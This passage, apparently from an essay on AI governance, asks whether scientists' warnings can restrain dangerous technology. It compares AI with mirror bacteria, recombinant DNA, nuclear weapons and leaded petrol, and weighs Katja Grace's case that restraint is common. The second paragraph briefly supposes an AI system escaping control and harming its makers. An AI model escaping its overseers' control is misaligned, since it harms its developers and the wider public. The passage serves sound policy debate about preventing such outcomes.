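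Many of the people warning about AI helped create it, as with recombinant DNA and mirror life. But AI is closer to the hydrogen bomb in cost, rivalry and enforcement. Cuéllar and his co-authors think the world can keep mirror bacteria from repeating the history of nuclear weapons, because nobody has made the bacteria yet and they offer few benefits. Neither reason applies to today's AI, which more than a billion people use, though nobody has yet built the superintelligence that worries people most. Sana Zakaria of RAND told Ireland that with AI "we're now playing catch-up".

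A country that built the hydrogen bomb could expect it to threaten mainly its enemies, but an AI system that escaped control could harm its makers as much as anyone. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that if such a system would probably destroy the world, making it is at least as useless as making a machine that sprays filth in your eyes, which probably nobody has ever built. People don't need a treaty to avoid making something when they know they would gain nothing from it, and mirror bacteria are now close to being such a case. By Grace's argument, a warning alone could be enough to prevent superintelligence if everyone who might build it believed the warning. But AI developers disagree about the danger, and Grace allows that a decision-maker may benefit from a risky system for years before the harm occurs.

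Smaller requests to AI companies more closely resemble the 1974 letter. Grace suggests that researchers meet, as they did at Asilomar, and agree on specific precautions for well-defined future situations, which might include pausing a line of research. She also suggests adapting the wartime physicists' arrangement. A journal would check a result, announce that it exists and record who was first, but keep the details secret, so that researchers could get credit without helping others build on the work. Both ideas are harder to apply to AI than to the earlier sciences. Most of the biologists at Asilomar worked for universities and depended on public grants, while much of the most advanced AI research happens inside companies that can pay for it themselves and needn't publish it.

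### Why there is no success rate

Grace thinks people wrongly treat restraint as radical. She lists technologies that she believes people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics:

- nuclear power and fracking
- genetically modified food, and gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population
- human cloning and the genetic alteration of babies
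- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons
- geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate
- new recreational drugs
- much medical research and research on people

She notes that few countries pursue human cloning or genetic alteration, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and might gain an advantage from it. China imprisoned a scientist who altered the genes of babies.

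Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. It is weaker evidence that warnings work, because regulation, public disgust and high costs also held back many of these technologies. Restraint isn't always wise. The list includes an American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year.

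We also can't estimate how often warnings succeed from famous cases. If we count recombinant DNA, CFCs and mirror life as successes and the two bombs as failures, warnings succeeded in three cases out of five. Even if those cases were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They aren't a random sample, and it is too early to count mirror life.

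Warnings that people ignored are easy to overlook. In the 1920s public-health scientists objected to adding lead to petrol, after several refinery workers had died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales for about a year while a government committee investigated, then resumed them. Ethanol could have served much the same purpose in engines, but drivers went on burning leaded petrol for decades, and the last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. Historians can also miss warnings that worked, because a researcher who quietly drops an idea after hearing one leaves nothing for them to count.
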